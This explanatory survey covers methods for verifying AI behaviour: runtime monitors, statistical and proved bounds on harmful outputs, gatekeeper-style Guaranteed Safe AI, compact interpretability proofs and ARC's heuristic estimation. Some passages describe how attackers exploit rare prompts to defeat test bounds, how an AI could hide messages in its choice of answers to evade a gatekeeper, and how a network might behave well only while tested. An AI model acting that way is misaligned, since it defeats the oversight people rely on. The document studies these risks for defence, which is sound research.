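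Other tools check a language model's actions while it runs. AgentSpec, for example, enforces rules on agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks. A rule might forbid deleting files outside one folder. If every action has to pass through a correct monitor, the agent can't break this rule, whatever its weights are. It could still do harm that no rule covers, such as emailing the files to a stranger.

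### What a clean test record proves

A developer can also sample prompts, run the model and count failures. Suppose 10,000 independent samples produce none. If the failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0003, so the developer can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.0003.

A popular service could receive a billion queries in a day or less, and a model at that limit would fail on about 300,000 of them. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take about three billion samples without a failure.

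The bound also applies only to the distribution that supplied the prompts. Suppose the model fails only on one strange type of prompt, but always fails on it, and this type makes up a millionth of the test distribution. There is a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 sampled prompts is of this type. The bound of 0.0003 still holds for the test distribution, but an attacker who sends only the strange prompts will see a failure every time. The distribution can also shift without an attacker, as new users arrive or people find new uses for the model.

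If no kind of prompt becomes more than ten times as common as it was in testing, the failure probability can rise at most tenfold, so the bound becomes 0.003. But nobody can guarantee such a limit when an attacker chooses the prompts, and the bound no longer holds if users can enter prompts that could never have appeared in testing. An updated model also has to be tested again, because the samples came from the old one.

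### Proving that a harmful answer is possible

A language model chooses each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If testing finds no failures, the lower bound on the probability of failure is zero, which leaves open whether the model can fail at all. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves lower bounds above zero for a single prompt.

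The possible answers form a tree, in which each branch adds a token and has a known probability. A checker, which can be a program or a person, decides whether a partial answer is already harmful. Suppose the model has a 0.001 probability of starting with "Sure" and then a 0.2 probability of producing a forbidden word. The probability of harm is then at least 0.0002. The algorithm adds the probabilities of the separate harmful branches it finds, and the total can't exceed the true probability of harm.

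The tree is too large to search completely, so the algorithm has to prioritise some branches. Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, average the model's internal activations over each group, and use the difference between the averages as a direction that represents harmfulness. The search favours likely branches whose activations point in that direction. If the direction represents harmfulness poorly, the search finds fewer harmful branches, but the bound is still valid because it counts only branches that the checker flagged.

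The experiments used Phi-4, a Microsoft model, and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The table compares the paper's lower bounds with the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens. The search considered the ten most likely tokens at each step, and the temperature, which controls randomness, was 1.

| Model | Request | Interval from sampling | Proved lower bound |
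|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Ingredients of an explosive, for peaceful use | 0 to 0.264 | 2.27 × 10^−14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | 0 to 0.052 | 4.25 × 10^−7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 0 to 0.092 | 7.91 × 10^−10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ways to rob a bank | 0 to 0.102 | 1.81 × 10^−8 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduced the bound for the bomb request to 3.76 × 10^−19.

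These bounds can prove that a model is able to give a harmful answer, but they can't certify that it is safe. For the bomb request, the true probability could still be anywhere from about one in two million to one in twenty. What counts as harmful also depends on the checker. For both explosives requests, it flagged any answer that named one of three chemicals, including acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, so some flagged answers may have been useless to a bomb-maker. Other researchers estimate rare failures from a network's internal structure, without a guaranteed bound.

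### Translating a transformer into an automaton

If a simpler machine behaved like a transformer, people could verify that machine instead. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a weighted automaton, which has a fixed number of states and stores one number for each. Each token has a fixed matrix that multiplies this list of numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of the final list. Algorithms already exist for comparing such automata and checking their properties.

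The translation starts by computing attention one token at a time. For a fixed query q, this requires only two running totals, one of the exponentials e^(q·k) and one of the values multiplied by those exponentials. Dividing the second total by the first gives the attention output. The published formulas mistakenly keep a running average, which already includes the division, and then divide again. This generally gives a wrong answer even for a single token, but leaving out the last division corrects it.

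The next step is to build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the function's output for the combined text. By a classical theorem, the smallest automaton that computes the function has as many states as the table's rank, which is the maximum number of linearly independent rows. Agarwal and colleagues limit the length of the beginnings and endings, approximate the table by one of low rank, and compute the automaton's matrices from the result.

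The translation leaves out much of the transformer. It covers only one attention layer and none of the other layers of a real model. It also fixes the query in advance, but the query comes from the last token, so each different last token needs its own recurrence. The automaton comes with no guarantee for texts beyond the length limit, and the low-rank approximation adds error even for texts within it.

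That error can be unavoidable. Suppose all scores are equal, the letter a has value 1, and the letter b has value 0. Attention then returns the share of a's in the text. For i a's followed by j b's, the table's entry is i/(i + j). Its rank grows without limit as the texts get longer, so no automaton with finitely many states can compute this function exactly.

The amount of computation required is an even greater obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of two tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a test that uses samples of a model's output to check whether the model is close to a given automaton, but the number of samples also grows exponentially with length. They have not yet tried the approach on a real transformer.

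### Verifying outputs instead of weights

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a way to avoid proofs about the weights. An AI system could produce a plan or a program by any method, but would have to supply a proof that the result met a specification. A small trusted program, the *gatekeeper*, would let the result take effect only after checking the proof. In a comment on Nora Ammann's defence of the approach, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Omohundro later accepted that bounding transformers directly is unlikely to be practical.

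*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, develops the idea into a general framework. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For example, the world model for an electricity grid might predict that demand over the next hour will be between 80 and 100 megawatts, and the specification might require supply to cover demand without exceeding 110. If the AI proposes supplying 105, the proof takes one line, even if the AI has a trillion parameters. But if demand actually reaches 120, the grid fails despite a correct proof. Ammann therefore recommends a monitor that compares the model with incoming data and switches to a cautious backup controller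 when they disagree. The main controller then needs only a proof that the backup could still recover a couple of steps ahead, rather than a proof of safety far into the future.

A harmful AI might also hide messages in its choice among several valid answers. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then pass on at most one bit of information, by giving the answer or withholding it.

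### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson objects that a proof applies only to a mathematical description, and that nobody can make the description reliable enough for the threats that matter most. One proposed use of proofs is to stop DNA synthesis machines from making dangerous viruses. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require detailed data about an entire human body and a simulation of the virus in it. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. Writing the specification is also difficult, because "harm" and "misinformation" have no precise definitions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and compares the biology required to a thousand years of progress.

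Ammann replies that a world model can be sound without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature is below 50 degrees is less precise than one that predicts 37.2, but it is enough to prove that nothing boils. For viruses, she suggests checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and rejecting any sequence that might help a virus enter a cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. Omohundro suggests a simpler version in which a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the proof would establish only that the machine makes nothing else.

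These replies answer only part of the objection. With Omohundro's list, nobody has to model the human body, and the specification is a simple string comparison, but people still have to judge which sequences are safe and protect the machine from tampering. Ammann's protein check is much less demanding than simulating a body, but someone must still show that the model of protein binding never misses a dangerous case, and only experiments can support that. Engineers have the same problem whenever they verify a controller together with a model of the system it controls, though it is manageable for a car's cruise control because the physics is well understood.

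Ammann considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots because natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety. She recommends it for areas such as power grids and supply chains. Critics commenting on her defence of the approach called it "vaporware" and asked for a working demonstration. Others replied that the framework was less than a year old and that funded projects would test it.

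### The British programme in 2026

The largest of these tests is a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. Dalrymple led it at first, and Ammann leads it now. The programme began in 2024 and originally planned to train specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow and demonstrate it on physical systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency cancelled the training because general models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for training went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

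The agency later also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the assumption that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from systems that operate behind it, so losing this assumption weakened the original plan. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

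The programme now focuses on cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write software along with proofs that it is correct. One possible demonstration is a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A firewall's inputs and outputs are already digital, so much of its specification doesn't need a model of the physical world.

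## Using an understanding of the internals to shorten a proof

Most verifiers don't use an explanation of how a trained network solves its task. Mechanistic interpretability, which reconstructs a network's algorithm from its weights, can provide one. If people know why a network treats thousands of inputs alike, they may be able to prove a result for all of them by checking one.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers. Each had a different random start and learned to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers aimed to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) sequences, weighted equally.

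Each proof consists of a general argument that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this architecture, and a record of running that program on one particular network. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. The program can do anything from running the network on every sequence, which gives the exact accuracy, to doing nothing and concluding that the accuracy is at least zero. Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies, 100 of which are variants of a single short proof.

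### How the network finds the largest number

The networks have one attention layer and no ReLU neurons. A network's scores for the 64 possible answers are the sum of three parts, small enough to examine as tables of numbers:

- The *QK circuit* sets how much attention each number in the sequence receives.
- The *OV circuit* determines how a number that receives attention changes the scores.
- The *direct path* adds a contribution from the last number that bypasses attention.

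In the QK table, the attention score rises by about 1.24 for each unit increase in a number, almost regardless of the last number. Because softmax is exponential, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. In the sequence (50, 49, 49, 49), the 50 gets 53% of the attention and the three 49s share the rest. A 50 gets more than 200,000 times the weight of a 40.

The OV table copies the number that receives attention, raising that number's score as an answer by about 22 more than it raises the average score of the others. Copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The direct path and the order of the sequence have little effect on the answer. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

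### Removing cases from the proof

Running a network on every sequence takes about 2^47 operations. The next proof is much shorter because the three parts are added together. It compares the right answer with a wrong one by subtracting the wrong answer's score from the right one's and multiplying the difference by the denominator of the softmax, which is always positive. The result is a sum with a separate contribution from each number in the sequence, and the right answer scores higher if the sum is positive.

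In the sequence (30, 12, 45, 20), the last number, 20, influences every attention score, so the proof keeps it fixed along with the largest number, 45. The contributions of 30 and 12 add up to at least twice the smaller contribution. So if the network is right on (30, 30, 45, 20) and (12, 12, 45, 20), it must also be right on (30, 12, 45, 20), apart from the small effect of order, for which the proof assumes the worst arrangement.

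The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are 87,360 ways to choose these three, and the third can appear in one, two or three copies. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of at least 0.9531. The bound drops because a sequence counts as an error whenever one of its simpler stand-ins fails.

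A sub-cubic proof can't consider every possible third number separately. But a number far below the largest gets almost no attention, so its exact value matters little. The proof therefore groups all such numbers and assigns the whole group the most harmful effect that any member has on the scores. It counts a sequence as an error if the runner-up is too close to the largest number for this grouping to work. It also replaces the direct path's contribution with its worst value over all possible last numbers.

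Adding the worst cases of two quantities can give a much weaker bound than necessary when both depend on the same number. Suppose f is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, while g lies between 9 and 11 when y = 0 and between −1 and 1 when y = 1. Their sum is never below 9, but adding their separate minimums, 0 and −1, gives a bound of −1. Moving g's average for each y into f fixes this. Then f becomes 10 in both cases, the remainder of g is at least −1, and the bound is 9. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof's bound falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

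Approximating the attention table shortens the proof further. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number receiving it, so multiplying one list of 64 row values by one list of 64 column values reproduces nearly all of the table's 4,096 entries. This is a *rank-one* approximation. The attention table's main component is about 620 times as strong as the next. The proof uses the approximation and bounds its error. The results table gives averages over the 151 networks.

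| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.9531 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention and direct path | 2^21 | 0.610 | 2^13 |

*Unexplained dimensions* measure how much of the network a proof still treats as a black box. They count the numbers needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming that the structure used in the proof is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 scores for each of 64^4 sequences, or 2^30 numbers. The cubic proof needs only the network's component tables, three of them 64 by 64 and two 64 by 4, which hold 12,800 numbers in total, or roughly 2^14.

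The saving in computation grows with the length of the input. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, around 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 88.4%, compared with an estimated true accuracy of 99.5%.

Across all the strategies, proofs that use more understanding of the network give weaker bounds, because they also compress it more. Among proofs of similar length, the bound is usually tighter when the interpretation fits the network better. For example, the simplified-attention proofs gave the tightest bounds on networks whose attention table was closest to rank one. Gross and colleagues left floating-point rounding for later work.

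### Leftover noise

Every interpretation of a network leaves something out, and a proof based on it has to assume the worst case for that remainder. How the proof bounds the remainder can affect the result more than the remainder's actual size. For the same networks, the proved accuracy was 0.0000034 with a standard bound on what a simplified direct path leaves out, and 0.633 with a better bound.

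The problem gets worse when several remainders are multiplied together. The attention table is a product of four matrices, and Gross and colleagues tried to save work by simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Suppose, for illustration, that this leaves each matrix with a remainder whose entries are all 0.1 or −0.1, with no pattern to the signs. Each entry in the product of the four remainders is then a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms, each 0.0001 or −0.0001. Most of these terms cancel, so the sum is typically about 0.018 in size. But a proof that doesn't track the signs must allow for all the terms having the same sign, which gives 3.28, about 180 times as much.

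In the real networks, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy bound worthless. Multiplying out the matrices shows how much of the error cancels, but the shorter proof was supposed to avoid that computation. In a deep network, the errors also pass through further layers, and there may be no shortcut. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the noise stays small, because the noise has no structure that a person could describe or a proof could exploit.

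### Modular addition and permutations

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The transformer has a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Earlier researchers had found that such networks place each number at an angle on a circle. Averaging the two positions gives a point whose direction is half the sum of the two angles. The ReLU layer then doubles that angle, but it was not known how.

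Yip and colleagues found that the neurons carry out numerical integration. Let s be the angle for the correct sum and t the angle for a possible answer. Each neuron has its own phase φ and contributes a rectangle under a curve. As the number of neurons grows, the sum of the rectangles approaches

∫ ReLU(cos(s/2 + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(s − t),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right side is largest when t = s, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The networks do this on several circles at once, with a different spacing of the numbers on each.

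This explanation gives an error bound that can be computed in one pass through the neurons, without running the network on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the gaps between neighbouring phases limit how far the rectangles can be from the integral. In the main network, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the integral's typical size, while the measured error was 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real. But the bound covers only how well the layer approximates the integral, so it doesn't establish the network's accuracy.

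*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proves accuracy for networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of such networks, and Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. In an idealised version of the network, the score of an answer z for inputs x and y depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which leaves every object in place exactly when z is correct. The idealised network is therefore right on every pair if it is right on one, so one run is enough to check them all. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones, and counts the pairs on which the difference is too small to change the answer.

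This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks departed from the explanation in one of two ways. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations, which concerns sets of inputs that a neuron treats alike, guaranteed nothing for any network.

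A poor bound is weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may simply be cruder than necessary. A good bound is much stronger evidence for the explanation. It is also stronger evidence than passing the usual test, in which researchers alter a network's activations and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. When Wu and colleagues applied the earlier team's version of that test to a network that the earlier explanation can't describe, the results still supported the explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods by standards from the philosophy of science and judge compact proofs a promising one. Jaburi also worked on the study of rearrangements.

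All of these networks have a single attention layer or a single hidden layer. Gross and colleagues consider it an open question whether the method can scale to larger networks. They think this depends largely on whether interpretability can scale, since a proof can use only what somebody has understood.

### Assuming that no further structure exists

The Alignment Research Center, which funded Gross and colleagues' project, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside their study, argues that proof is too strict a standard because it has to cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. Showing that these are harmless would require proving that they contain no hidden pattern.

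Mathematicians can rarely prove the absence of a pattern. The decimal digits of π look random, and everyone expects a tenth of them to be zeros, but nobody had proved this when the centre used the example. The outputs of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data, also look random, but there is no proof of that either. The simple argument for the expected answer in each case is that we should treat the digits or outputs as random because nobody has pointed out a reason not to.

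The centre proposes to reason about networks in the same way. A *heuristic explanation* is an argument that estimates a network's behaviour by assuming no structure beyond what has been pointed out. Interpretability researchers already do this informally. If a neuron that detects small curves feeds one that detects larger curves, they conclude that the first helps to activate the second. A proof would also have to rule out some other neuron that cancels the effect, whereas in a heuristic explanation, researchers assume there is none until somebody finds one.

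Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at the centre, wrote a heuristic explanation for the largest-of-four network. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds.

### Surprise accounting

Proofs have a natural measure of quality, since a shorter proof or a tighter bound is better. For heuristic explanations the centre uses *surprise accounting*, which measures in bits how surprising a behaviour remains once the explanation is known:

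total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences noted in the explanation, with one bit for each two-way choice that happened to fit. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be by chance, given the explanation. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit.

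The centre's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top half combines the eight inputs into one value, the bottom half does the same with different gates, and a final OR gate joins the two values. The circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs, and the task is to explain why.

With no explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE, so each of the 256 outputs carries one bit. The total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits, which matches the number of cases in a brute-force proof.

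*The last gate is an OR.* Stating this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each output now carries log2(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The total is 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.

*The NOT gates follow a pattern.* Each connection in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In each of the seven later pairs, either both connections have one or neither does. These 15 coincidences add 15 bits to the explanation, for a total of 16.

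Partner values therefore start out as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. At the next layer, two partner gates preserve the opposition if one is an AND and the other an OR. If they are the same type, no correlation remains on average. Nobody has yet pointed out a pattern in the gate types, so the explanation treats them as random, and the correlation halves at each of three layers, to −0.125. The two inputs of the final OR gate are then both FALSE with probability (1 − 0.125)/4 = 0.21875, and the output is TRUE with probability 0.78125. The 256 outputs carry 91.17 bits, for a total of 107.17, so adding the extra 15 bits has lowered the total only slightly.

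*The gate types follow a pattern too.* Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so the explanation now takes 23 bits. Together, the two patterns make the bottom half the negation of the top half, by De Morgan's laws, the rules for negating AND and OR. Either a statement or its negation is always true, so the output must be TRUE. That leaves 0 bits of surprise, for a total of 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

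The last explanation is also a proof, but the second and third are not. Someone who stopped at the third would estimate that the circuit outputs TRUE 78% of the time, when it always does. The example also shows when to stop looking for a better explanation. The designer chose the top half at random and copied its negation into the bottom half, which fixed 23 choices. A 23-bit explanation accounts for all of them. For a trained network, one would compare the size of the explanation with the amount of optimisation that went into training.

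### What assurance an estimate gives

A heuristic estimate is the best guess from the structure known so far, and newly discovered structure can overturn it. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a network whose output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million. But finding a correlation between the conditions could show that the estimate is too low.

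But if one unusual kind of input triggers all three conditions, the true probability could be as high as 10^−6, a trillion times the estimate. Ordinary testing would probably reveal an error that large, because three million random samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The same test would probably miss a true rate of 10^−10, which is still a hundred million times the estimate.

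The program that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues run to produce compact proofs takes an interpretation of the network as input. A wrong interpretation can weaken the resulting bound but can't make it invalid. The estimators that the centre wants to build wouldn't check the explanations they are given, so a false explanation could produce a confident and badly wrong estimate. An estimate therefore can't replace a certificate where an attacker may have designed the network. It could still be useful for comparing networks, or for finding failures that are too rare to turn up in tests.

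The centre's confidence that estimates can be made reliable rests on a conjecture, the *no-coincidence principle*. It says that if a network behaves in a way that a good heuristic estimate makes very unlikely, there must be a structural reason, which someone could point out to correct the estimate. Even if this is true, finding the reason may be hard. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal overview by one of its researchers, discusses one possible obstacle, obfuscation. Most cryptographers believe that it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. The centre therefore plans to monitor training and record structure as it forms.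 It would accept using as much computation to produce the explanation as to train the network.

### Estimates compared with sampling

Since 2025 the centre has judged its methods by whether they can estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that this is possible for every architecture, given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation is meant for an algorithm, so it may be about as long as the network's list of weights and just as hard for people to read. In the work on compact proofs, by contrast, people had to understand the network first.

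The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a term the centre has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimator may never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network's known structure suggests that its average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs out of 2^n. A sampler would estimate an average of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would estimate 100/2^n because it has no explanation that connects those inputs with the rest. The rule is meant to guard against a network that behaves well only when somebody is testing it, though it seems unreasonable in this example.

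The most developed result concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary feedforward networks whose inputs follow a normal distribution. For example, if the input to a single ReLU neuron is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

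In a wide network, a neuron in a later layer adds up many small contributions, so its input is close to normally distributed. The algorithm describes each layer's activations by their *cumulants*. The first two are the means and the covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm computes each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, then takes the mean from the last layer. Keeping higher cumulants takes more computation and gives a more accurate answer.

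To reach a mean squared error of about ε² on a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, when ε² is no larger than about 1/n². Experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and four hidden layers agree with this result. The method beat sampling across amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, which matters for safety because the worst failures may also be the rarest.

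The guarantee is an average over random weights, so it gives little assurance about any particular trained network, whose weights may contain unexpected structure. AIcrowd, which runs a public contest with the Alignment Research Center, says that the methods also break down as networks get deeper. The centre's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promises at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, again for random weights.

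Work on trained networks is at an earlier stage. In 2025 the centre reported substantial progress, but not a complete solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights. The 2026 overview also describes unsolved problems with real data. An estimator needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and for chatbot questions this has to come from samples. The overview considers this acceptable because training may have shaped a network to look good to its developers, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data to fool them. It acknowledges that the centre does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and passing it to an estimator, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

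Even very small trained networks remain hard to explain completely. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as a challenge to other researchers. The largest network that the centre believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters.

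## Finding circuits with proven properties

Researchers can often tell which parts of a network produce a behaviour before they understand how those parts work. They usually find these parts by *circuit discovery*, which starts from a set of example inputs. A program removes one component at a time, such as a neuron, an image filter or a connection, and compares the new output on the examples with the original output. If the outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance, the program puts the component back. The components that remain form the circuit.

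Later layers still need a value in place of each removed component, and researchers call the choice of this value *patching*. Zero is the simplest choice, but the intact network may never produce zero there, so later layers may behave unusually. Other choices are the component's average activation or its activation on a different input.

The maximum network, ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2), shows why agreement on the examples is weak evidence. Suppose the only example is (0.95, 1) and the tolerance is 0.1. The first and third neurons are inactive there, so the program removes both and keeps ReLU(x2) as the circuit. The circuit and the network both output 1. But at (1.05, 0.9), where each input has moved by 0.1, the network outputs 1.05 and the circuit outputs 0.9, a difference larger than the tolerance. More examples would narrow the gaps between tested points but still leave untested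 inputs between them.

### Verifying the circuit and the network together

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace the comparison on examples with a query to the verifier α,β-CROWN. They join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, where both halves receive the same input. In the copy, they fix everything outside the circuit at zero or another constant. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than the tolerance everywhere in a small box around each example.

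If each input can move by up to 0.1 around (0.95, 1), the outputs in the earlier example differ by exactly ReLU(x1 − x2). This difference is at most 1.05 − 0.9 = 0.15, so the circuit passes with a tolerance of 0.2 and fails with a tolerance of 0.1.

The same approach can test whether the circuit works only for certain patching values. The circuit receives the fixed input, while the full network receives another input z that can be anywhere in a box. Extra connections copy the activations of the removed components from the full network into the circuit. The verifier must prove that the circuit's output stays within the tolerance for every z. In the example, the first neuron's patched activation ranges from 0 to 0.15, so the circuit's output ranges from 1 to 1.15. The verifier can check both guarantees in a single query by using a network with three branches.

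### Four grades of minimality

Every network is a perfectly faithful circuit for itself, so a faithful circuit is informative only if it leaves something out. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a toy network that reads two bits, x1 and x2. It has six components:

- v1 outputs x2.
- v2 and v3 both output x1.
- v4 and v5 both output x1 XOR x2, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1.
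- v6 always outputs 0.

The network combines all six components with XOR. Identical components cancel in pairs, so the network outputs x2. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x2 on all four possible inputs.

A *quasi-minimal* circuit has at least one component that it can't lose. The circuit {v1, v6} qualifies because it needs v1, although v6 does nothing. In a *locally minimal* circuit, removing any single component breaks the behaviour. This is true of {v1, v2, v3}, even though removing v2 and v3 together would do no harm. A *subset-minimal* circuit, such as {v2, v4}, contains no smaller faithful circuit. A *cardinally minimal* circuit has the fewest components of any faithful circuit in the network, which here means {v1}. (The paper's own example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, v1 to v5, is in fact locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output.)

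Removing one component at a time can leave a circuit that still contains a smaller faithful one. Starting from the full toy network, the program can remove v6, but then removing any one of the remaining components changes the output. It therefore stops at v1 to v5, although v1 alone is faithful. This can't happen if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it. To see why, suppose the program returned a circuit that contained a smaller faithful one, and let c be a component in the returned circuit but not in the smaller one. When the program tried removing c, the components that were left included the whole smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they were faithful, and the program would have removed c. Faithfulness isn't monotonic in the toy network, since adding v2 to {v1} breaks it.

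Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic under three conditions. The certificate must cover both guarantees at once, the region that supplies patched values must include the input region, and any values that components can take separately must also be able to occur together. Under these conditions, adding a component replaces its patched value with one that the certificate already covers, so the circuit stays faithful.

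The last condition is much more restrictive than it looks. The activations of one layer determine those of the next, so two layers can't vary independently, and the condition can hold only if later layers stay constant over the whole region. All the networks in the experiments have components in more than one layer, so the theorem probably doesn't apply to them and their circuits may not be subset-minimal, though the certificates of faithfulness still hold. A stricter test, in which each patched activation varies independently within its interval bounds, would restore monotonicity.

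Hadad and colleagues look for the smallest circuit using *blocking sets*, groups of components whose joint removal breaks the full network. If faithfulness is monotonic, a circuit is faithful exactly when it includes at least one member of every blocking set. For example, if the blocking sets are {a}, {b, c} and any larger sets that contain them, the smallest faithful circuits are {a, b} and {a, c}. The program lists blocking sets of up to three components and finds the smallest group that includes a member of each, which gives a lower limit on circuit size. On a small digit classifier, this took thousands of queries per image. Some of the circuits found by removing one component at a time matched this limit in size.

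### Results on small vision networks

The experiments used four networks. The first classifies digits and has 34 neurons and 10,479 parameters. The second classifies photographs, the third classifies traffic signs, and the fourth estimates control values for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway. Each circuit came from a batch of three images. The limit on how much each pixel could change ranged from 0.001 to 0.015, depending on the network. The table gives averages over at least 100 batches.

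| Network | Components | Size of sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that passed verification | Size of certified circuits | Time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
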